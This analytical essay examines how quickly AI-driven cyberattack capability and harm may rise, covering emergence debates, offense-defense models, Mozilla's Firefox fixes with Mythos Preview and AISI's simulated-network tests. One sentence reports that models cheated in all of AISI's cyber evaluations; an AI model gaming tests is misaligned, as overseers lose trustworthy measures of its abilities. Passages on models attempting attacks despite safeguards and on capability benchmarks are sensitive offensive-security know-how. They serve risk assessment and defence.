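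Some apparent jumps in AI ability came from the way researchers measured it. Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that over 92 percent of the reported jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as most likely, and the other only if its answer matched the expected text exactly.

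They then rescored LaMDA, a family of Google language models, on tasks where it had seemed to improve suddenly. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers. They also created an artificial jump in a network that reconstructs images, by counting an image as a success only when its error fell below a fixed limit.

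Later researchers have disputed how much this explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total improvement by the median improvement between one model size and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total improvement is 85 points and the median is 10, so the formula gives 8.5. That is too low to count as a jump under Schaeffer and colleagues' criterion, even though the largest model scored 70 points higher than the next largest.

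Du and colleagues found a tipping point in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by testing models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score all improved markedly once the model's average prediction error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes abrupt shifts in several continuous measures at once.

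*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers from different random starting points. The models' scores fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous scale. The average over many training runs could therefore rise smoothly even if each model either acquires the ability or doesn't. Attackers use particular models, so defenders could not rely much on a smooth average.

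Whether a jump comes from the model or from the scoring matters less for misuse, because an attack often either fully succeeds or fails. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* makes the related point that a score must be judged partly by what it shows about mastery of the task.

Specialisation makes attacks less all-or-nothing. Some criminal groups only break into networks and leave the rest of the attack to others, so an intruder who can complete just the first few steps may still be able to sell the access. Because this market splits a long attack into shorter jobs, more attackers can profit before any of them can complete the whole attack.

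### Averaging over many thresholds

Total harm can rise smoothly even if every attack is all or nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how a result jumps from 0 to 1 when a steadily rising score z passes the threshold τ required for success. But if there are many thresholds, each small increase in z passes only a few of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an informal version of this argument about the economy in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they expect AI to become useful enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different sectors. To apply it to hacking, give each pair of attacker and target the month in which AI makes that attack worthwhile. Suppose that progress is steady, that each pair adds the same yearly harm once it passes its threshold, and that defences don't change. Then:

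share of the total rise completed by month t = share of thresholds at or before month t

If the thresholds have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with average month m and standard deviation s, this share is

F(t) = Φ((t − m) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It reaches 10 percent at m − 1.28s and 90 percent at m + 1.28s, so:

time from 10 to 90 percent = 2.56 × s

The rise takes about 61 months if s is 24 months, and about 5 months if s is 2 months. For a developer that needs a year to build safeguards, the longer rise is gradual and the shorter one is sudden. The formula is therefore consistent with either view, and the disagreement is about the size of s, which nobody seems to have measured directly.

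If some attacks do more damage than others, their thresholds must carry more weight. Suppose that 30 percent of the eventual rise comes from attacks on one widely used program, with s at 2 months, and the rest comes from attacks on varied targets, with s at 24 months and the same average month. The rise from 10 to 90 percent would still take about 51 months, but 30 percent of the whole increase would occur in the middle five months. If all the attacks were on varied targets, only about 8.5 percent would. A rise that looks gradual overall can therefore contain a jump that matters a great deal to defenders.

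### What narrows the spread

Shared software is one reason s might be small. Millions of computers can run the same version of a program with the same flaw, so an exploit that works on one may work on most of the others. The computers still differ in security settings, network design and patching speed, but much less than if every organisation had written its own software.

Releasing a model's weights can narrow the differences among attackers, because anyone can download and run the model and the developer cannot later withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A release removes differences in access, but attackers still differ in skill, motive and the ability to launder money. Skilled criminals could remove some of these remaining differences by packaging a model into a service for beginners. Hughes and colleagues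 call the extreme case, which they present as hypothetical, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and think it could bring something close to a step change.

The table shows how such changes would affect the calculation. If differences among attackers contribute a standard deviation of 20 months, differences among targets contribute 13, and the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(20² + 13²), or about 24 months.

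| Situation | Spread (s) | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and targets both differ | 24 months | 61 months |
| A release removes all differences between attackers | 13 months | 33 months |
| Attackers and targets both differ, but AI progresses faster | 14 months | 36 months |
| Attackers have the same tools and nearly all targets share a flaw | 2 months | 5 months |

The third row uses AISI's estimates of how fast time horizons on hacking tasks double. At a doubling time of 8 months, a spread of 24 months equals three doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same three doublings take 14 months. The thresholds are just as far apart in capability, but AI moves from one to the next in less time.

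Progress also comes in steps, one with each model release. If a new model brings six months of progress at once, it passes at most 10 percent of the thresholds when s is 24 months, but up to 87 percent when s is 2 months.

The five-month figure assumes that each attack goes suddenly from causing no harm to causing its full harm. If each attack took 21 months to go from 10 to 90 percent success, as Ord's model implies at the faster pace, total harm would take about 22 months to rise, even with s at 2. The rise would be shorter if attackers waited until an attack was profitable, because they would cause no harm before then.

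### Metasploit and Shodan

Security experts have worried before about tools that seemed to make hacking accessible to everyone. H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free framework with ready-made exploits, in 2003. John Matherly launched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, in 2009, and CNN later called it "the scariest search engine on the Internet".

Attackers who used Metasploit or Shodan still had to get past other defences and make money from what they found. Metasploit made known flaws easier to exploit, but software makers could patch those flaws and defenders could run the same exploits to test their own systems. Shodan could show which devices were exposed, but it did not break into them, and owners could use the same search to find their own exposed devices.

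Attacks still happened during this period. Elze recalls when exploits for web browsers were "sitting in Metasploit" and criminals could cheaply rent Blackhole, a kit that attacked visitors' browsers. These attacks became less profitable after browser makers removed vulnerable add-ons such as Java and Flash, and operating systems gained stronger protections. Chip cards and better encryption likewise made stealing card details from shops less worthwhile. Attackers then moved on to other weaknesses.

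This history supports the view that defenders eventually adapt, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly harm rises before they do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that early internet worms, programs that spread between computers on their own, completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

The comparison with Metasploit is also imperfect because people had to write its exploits, which limited how fast the collection could grow. Models such as Mythos Preview can now write exploits themselves.

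## The view that defenders gain enough to offset the jump

People who hold the third view accept that AI may quickly become good enough to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. They expect any surge in harm to be small or short because defenders will use the same ability to fix flaws. Software makers, for example, can run the same models as attackers on their own code.

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier predicts a flood of attacks through newly found flaws and, at the same time, a flood of software updates. In the longer term, he expects AI to find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software, which should favour defenders. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, the company also expects a difficult transition that may favour attackers,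 followed by a lasting benefit to defenders.

Neither forecast gives the length of the transition. If the surge adds $100 billion a year to worldwide damage and ends after two years, it still costs $200 billion, and it may end before a hospital has replaced much of its equipment.

History gives the third view some support. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that new technologies have seldom shifted the balance much. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises him as arguing that computer attackers and defenders have both become far more capable, but that attacks have not become more common relative to computer use. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict, which Tabarrok uses as evidence, don't measure the balance. Counts of cyberattacks have a similar weakness,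 because they depend on how many people want to attack as well as on how easy it is. A balance that is stable over decades can also tip for a few years, as it did in the time of the early internet worms.

Fully offsetting a surge in attacks is hard. If AI lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, and each success does as much damage as before, defenders must cut each attempt's chance of success by 90 percent to keep yearly harm the same.

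### Why more searching can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) makes the best-known theoretical argument for "worse, then better." It examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws in the same software.

Suppose the software contains N flaws. Defenders patch every flaw they find, so attackers benefit only from flaws that they alone have found. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. If attackers find A flaws and defenders find D, then on average:

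zero-days that attackers hold = A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows the result for a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column, an addition to the model, counts the flaws that at least one side has found. If attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, this is roughly the number open to attack on a device that never receives updates.

| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Zero-days attackers hold | Open on a device without updates |
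|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 190 |
| 300 | 90 | 210 | 510 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| 700 | 490 | 210 | 910 |
| 900 | 810 | 90 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

When attackers and defenders have not searched much, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more zero-days. The number of zero-days peaks when each side has found half the flaws. After that, defenders have already patched most of what attackers find, and the number falls to zero.

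Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. A small army leaves gaps in its line that an invader can break through, but a large enough army can hold the whole border. The pattern appears whenever a fully defended point is nearly safe, defenders can eventually cover every point, attackers find gaps before then, and an attack fails if every point holds. Software meets the first condition only if the patch reaches the computer. On a device that doesn't get updates, more searching for vulnerabilities by either side makes the device less secure.

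The model also shows why it matters who gets a new tool first. If defenders have found 900 flaws and attackers 100, attackers hold about 10 zero-days. If those numbers are reversed, attackers hold about 810. A sudden improvement in AI could therefore take defenders past the dangerous middle of the table, if they use it first and patch the flaws they find.

But one zero-day may be all an attacker needs. Garfinkel and Dafoe define one measure of the offense-defense balance as the defenders' effort divided by the least effort attackers need to reach a given level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. If success means an average of one zero-day, the measure is 90 when defenders have found 100 of the 1,000 flaws, 250 at 500 flaws, 90 again at 900, and about 10 at 990. To end up better off by this measure, defenders have to find almost all the flaws or build software so that an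 attacker needs several at once.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws. If defenders also find 80 of the first 100 flaws that attackers find, attackers hold 20 zero-days, compared with 90 if defenders find only 10 of them. An overlap that large could happen if both sides use the same few AI models.

### Project Glasswing

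Anthropic tried to give defenders such a lead. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* lists major technology, security and financial companies among the participants, along with the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main worry was the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks.

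Anthropic hoped the project would help give defenders a "durable advantage". Within a few weeks, Anthropic had used the AI model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. However, according to daily.dev, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published its report. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, unpatched flaws don't yet count towards the defenders' total.

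The lead was also short. Participants had Mythos Preview for about two months before the general release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Schneier argues that there was hardly any lead, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on sale with comparable ability and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) qualifies both points. GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the April version at writing exploits. Aisle showed that small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, which may be much easier than finding them in a large program.

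To see what difference Mythos Preview made to defenders, Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organisations using the model had entered in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The number was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further, because flaws take time to reach the catalogue.

These figures show that the companies found many more flaws, but not that the new model was the reason. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI warns that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. A fairer test would give an older model the same budget and code. VulnCheck counted a 45 percent rise in all published flaws, which suggests that the increase at these 21 organisations was much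 steeper than elsewhere.

### The Firefox fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed record of what defenders did with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed about 22 security flaws a month in 2025, judging by figures that the software developer Simon Willison took from its chart. The number rose to 61 in February 2026 and 76 in March, then jumped to 423 in April.

In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla breaks down the April total of 423 fixes. Its first evaluation of Mythos Preview accounted for 271, people outside Mozilla reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models, and a third from older methods such as *fuzzing*, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for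 roughly 308 of the fixes, or 73 percent.

Mozilla rated 180 of the first 271 flaws as high severity, but it didn't build exploits to check whether attackers could use them. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over a computer. Many of the model's attempts to get through one of these layers failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser some years earlier. One redesign like this can block a whole family of attacks, including ones that depend on flaws nobody has found.

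Firefox's flaws had not run out by the autumn. For Firefox 155, announced on 1 September, Mozilla (2026) listed 25 individual flaws, ten of them high severity, and four bundles of flaws that its own staff had found. A release at the end of that month fixed 76, according to Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026). TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that Firefox 159 fixed 167 in late October and credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find them. OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. These may overlap with the 167 fixed in Firefox 159.

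These numbers cannot be compared directly with April's 423, which covers a whole month rather than one release. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, and that it now lists each flaw its staff find separately instead of bundling them. They warn that such counts are not a reliable measure of security. Some of the flaws found in the autumn may also have been in code written after April. It is therefore unclear whether the supply of flaws is shrinking.

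### Whether flaws run out

Researchers have argued for two decades about how much patching helps defenders. If flaws are sparse, each patch removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find, but if flaws are dense, attackers can find another one.

Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to have found it too, so searching for flaws does defenders little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who recount this argument, say that the most sophisticated study of how often different people find the same flaw, published by the RAND Corporation in 2017, supports Rescorla's claim but doesn't settle it. There is also evidence on the other side. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that the rate at which people reported flaws in the oldest code of the OpenBSD operating system was falling, though slowly.

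Both findings fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. When each side has found 100 of 1,000 flaws, defenders have found only a tenth of the flaws attackers have, much as Rescorla argued, but that share rises to nine-tenths when each side has found 900. Whether flaws are effectively sparse or dense therefore depends on how hard people search as well as how many flaws exist. Rescorla was writing about human searchers, and searching takes much less effort with AI.

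Mozilla is optimistic, concluding in *The zero-days are numbered*, its April announcement of the 271 fixes, that "the defects are finite." Mythos Preview seemed able to find every kind of flaw that people can find, and Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. There would be many more flaws to fix if each new model discovered kinds that nobody had thought of, but Mozilla doubts that this will happen because engineers designed Firefox in separate parts that people can understand. However, one evaluation can't reveal the flaws that a later model will find, and Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not yet found all the existing ones.

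Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may be closer to running out of undiscovered flaws. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, and few programs have had as many security reviews. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was any better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. The third view predicts this result for software that people have searched thoroughly, but these tools may all miss the same flaws.

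The model leaves out the flaws that new code adds. Suppose that each month developers add 20 flaws to a program, and defenders find and fix 10 percent of the flaws in it. The number of flaws will settle at 20 / 0.1 = 200. If AI helps developers write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, the number will settle at 600, unless defenders also triple the share they fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

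Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026) describes AI-written code as generally full of flaws in April 2026. Models had learned from insecure code, and many people who used them to program knew little about security. Schneier expects the code to improve, especially if AI checks it before release. Mozilla planned to scan each change to Firefox as developers added it. Catching a flaw at that stage is better for users than patching it later, because attackers never see a patch to learn from. In a footnote to *The zero-days are numbered*, however, Mozilla warns that AI could make programs too complex for people to understand, and flaws might then become harder to find at the same pace as the tools improve.

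Schneier also expects people to have AI write small programs for their own use. Attackers usually can't get the code of such a program, and a flaw in it affects few others. If this became common, targets would differ more, and the thresholds at which attacks become worthwhile would be further apart. The benefit would be smaller if many of these programs used the same components.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

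The main objection to the third view is that AI has sped up finding bugs more than fixing them. Early in 2026, Mozilla had to treat even the first batch of more than 100 bug reports from Anthropic as an emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). It called in several engineering teams to check the reports and write patches. By May, over 100 people had contributed code to the wider effort. Many open-source projects, however, have only a handful of maintainers.

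Those maintainers also have to deal with false reports. Mozilla says that, until recently, AI-generated reports to open-source projects were mostly known as "unwanted slop" because they took seconds to produce and much longer to disprove. Better models make fewer false reports but give maintainers more real flaws to fix. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, an automated news summary, says that Anthropic found about 6,200 serious flaws in open-source projects and had seen only 100 patches, with a 94 percent drop between reporting and patching. If these figures are right, maintainers had received reports of only about 1,700 of the flaws, so much of the delay came before they could start working on fixes.

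A patch then has to reach users. Large organisations test updates before installing them, because a faulty update can stop important systems. Many cameras, cars and industrial machines run software that has no security team, and some can't receive updates at all. The patch may also help attackers. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Mozilla saw signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 could use a published Firefox fix to attack older versions. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch and "push those patches out to users quickly".

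Supporters of the third view reply that AI can speed up the repairs too. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may help defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves people time. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws. In the CSO essay, Schneier imagines AI testing each update on a copy of a customer's systems, so that large organisations could install it sooner. Where no patch is possible, AI might recognise attacks and block them before they reach the vulnerable software.

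Most of these gains haven't happened yet. Schneier is less confident that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because fixing a flaw requires understanding how the whole program works. Defensive AI systems could also become targets, because attackers can manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Even with better tools, it would still be unclear who will pay to repair a device whose maker has gone out of business.

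### Which systems the view covers

The third view is most convincing for software such as a major web browser, whose well-funded maker controls the code and can update it automatically. Cloud services have a further advantage because the provider can fix the copy that all its customers use. In these cases, the surge could be brief, or defenders could avoid most of it by searching for vulnerabilities before attackers do.

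This view is less convincing for open-source components that a few volunteers maintain, and for software that large organisations run on their own computers. Defenders can fix the flaws in these systems, but how long that takes depends more on staff and money than on the quality of the AI.

The view doesn't cover devices that never receive updates. A hospital scanner may share old code with a newer product, and each patch for that product can then reveal a flaw in the scanner. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network, protect it in other ways or replace it, but it can't use the patch.

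The view also doesn't cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as phishing. Schneier expects intruders to rely more on these attacks as software improves. If a third of all break-ins began with a software flaw, for example, fixing every flaw would prevent at most a third of them, and fewer if the attackers switched methods. A typical hospital has up-to-date browsers, old scanners and busy staff on the same network, and an intruder can try to get in through any of them.

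## Whether measured cyber capability has risen smoothly

The three views differ over what a smooth rise in hacking ability would lead to, but the rise may not have been smooth. Until early 2026, scores stayed close to a smooth, gradually accelerating trend. Several models since April 2026 have scored far above that trend, and many of the tests are now too easy to measure their full ability.

### Time horizons

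AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old and new ones on equal terms. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is 5.9-fold growth per year.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. METR's results on general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

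Other researchers have found similar doubling times for hacking. *Extending cyber task horizons* describes an estimate from June 2025 of about 5 months, when the best models had a 50 percent time horizon of six minutes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, gives 5.7 months for models released since 2024, but 9.8 months for all models since 2019. Growth had therefore already sped up before 2026. Anyone who had fitted a single trend to all the data since 2019 would have expected horizons to grow 2.3-fold a year, when they were growing more than fourfold.

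Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not measure precisely how much better because its tasks were not hard enough. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent, a test must include tasks that the model often fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

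The token limit also affects the measured pace. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens. Undetected cheating, by contrast, would make scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

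### Simulated networks

AISI's test The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. The average number of steps completed rose much less, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. This fits the earlier argument about long chains of steps.

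The 6 completions of The Last Ones in 10 attempts mentioned earlier came from a later version of Mythos Preview. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, and the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at The Last Ones. Two equally good models with nine successes between them in 20 attempts, 10 each, would differ by at least three successes about 37 percent of the time. The Cooling Tower completions are stronger evidence of an improvement.

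Both networks were easy targets because they were undefended, the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts, and the designers had built in a route to the final goal.

AISI removed that last advantage in Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its own. Both newer models had their cyber safeguards switched off for these runs.

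AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

A change from no successes to only successes doesn't show how far apart the models are, even though it looks like a very sharp break. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed at an early step or just short of the end, and a count of completed runs treats these failures alike. The count also can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, although they differ in speed and cost. Constantin gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for a successful run by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

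### Seven months or ninetyfold

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the earlier trend would have produced in about November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of the trend, though the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

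Much of that lead came from newer or harder tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks. Several older tests were nearly *saturated*, meaning the best models had almost no room left to improve on them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it found that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model. An index of only the older tests would have hidden most of the jump.

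A test can be saturated well below 100 percent. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in ExploitGym allow an attacker to take control, even with standard defences off. Epoch AI therefore treats about 65 percent as the highest possible score.

The jump looks much larger in Anthropic's test on Firefox 147, where Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, the counts given earlier. The model receives 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser and must turn them into working exploits against the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, which Anthropic runs separately from the rest of the browser. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 made "several hundred attempts" and that Mythos Preview partly succeeded another 29 times.

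*Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, reports that Mythos Preview fully or partially succeeded in 84 percent of its attempts. It had 210 such successes, so it must have made 250 attempts, which would fit five for each category of crash. Its rate of full success was therefore 72 percent. If Opus 4.6 also made 250 attempts, its rate of full success was 0.8 percent, and Mythos Preview's was 90 times as high.

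The ratio is so large partly because Opus 4.6 started close to zero. To see how much this matters, suppose that Mythos Preview was nine months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6: the two months between their releases, plus the seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, its time horizon would be 3.8 times as long. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of a task, as in Ord's model, then:

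new success rate = (old success rate)^(1/3.8)

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase in successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 28% | 35-fold |
| 5% | 45% | 9-fold |
| 20% | 65% | 3.3-fold |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7-fold |
| 90% | 97% | 1.1-fold |

The same nine months of progress multiply successes by 35 on a task an AI model almost always fails, but hardly change the result on a task it usually completes. This explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two measurements. In this statistical model, going from 0.8 to 72 percent would take about 18 months of progress, twice as much as the index suggests.

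The make-up of the Firefox test may explain the rest. Without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit, Mythos Preview's rate of full success falls to 4.4 percent. The headline count therefore depends heavily on whether a model can exploit two particular flaws, while Epoch AI's index averages over many hundreds of tasks. Opus 4.6 also came closer to succeeding than its two exploits suggest. When partial successes are included, the rate rose about 5.5-fold, from 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6 to 84 percent for Mythos Preview.

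The ninetyfold increase would matter to an attacker who wanted to exploit those two flaws, but the index is more useful for predicting how the next model will do on other tasks.

### Results since June 2026

Anthropic's next models made smaller gains. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent of runs and Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7 percent. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has no result yet.

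OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a larger jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, a set of shorter tasks, and FrontierCyber. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges against real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table also includes both models' results on Zero Energy and ExploitBench.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
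| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

Depending on the row, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on its predecessor, improved substantially, or went from complete failure to complete success. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench give the best measure of the overall improvement, because neither model scored close to 0 or 100 percent on them. Their results are similar, with the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rising 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber and 3.9-fold on CyScenarioBench.

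The first row matters for real attacks because an undefended network doesn't test the ability to avoid detection. If performance on that skill stays near 50 percent while the other skills improve, it could become the missing component that holds back attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-6 Astra also solved none of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, and Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

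Models have been reaching top scores on new tests almost as fast as researchers can build them. ExploitBench was released in the spring of 2026 because the existing tests were too easy. On 5 September, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reported that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored only 39.0 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score doesn't mean that the model can exploit any flaw in the software that ExploitBench covers.

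### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can't withdraw or monitor a model once they have released its weights. The time these open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available without effective safeguards.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Lyptus Research estimated that the earlier GLM-5 lagged by 5.7 months.

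These comparisons are with models from before the April jump, and AISI warns that they don't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The first partial evidence on this came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

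Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure:

- Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, which puts Kimi K3 about three months behind.
- Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which puts it about five months behind. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.
- On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, for none of the 41 flaws. The leading American models did so for 20 on average.

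Open-weight models were improving, but in exploit writing they had not yet repeated the jump that closed models made in the spring. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 100 percent.

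### A break or a faster trend

AISI wrote in the spring that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. If the break was isolated, later models should stay about seven months ahead of the old trend line on Epoch AI's index. If the trend is now faster, later models' lead should keep growing. For example, if progress has been twice as fast since April, a model released in December should be about 15 months ahead. A third possibility was that the jump brought forward several months of progress, so later models would improve little until the old trend line caught up in about November.

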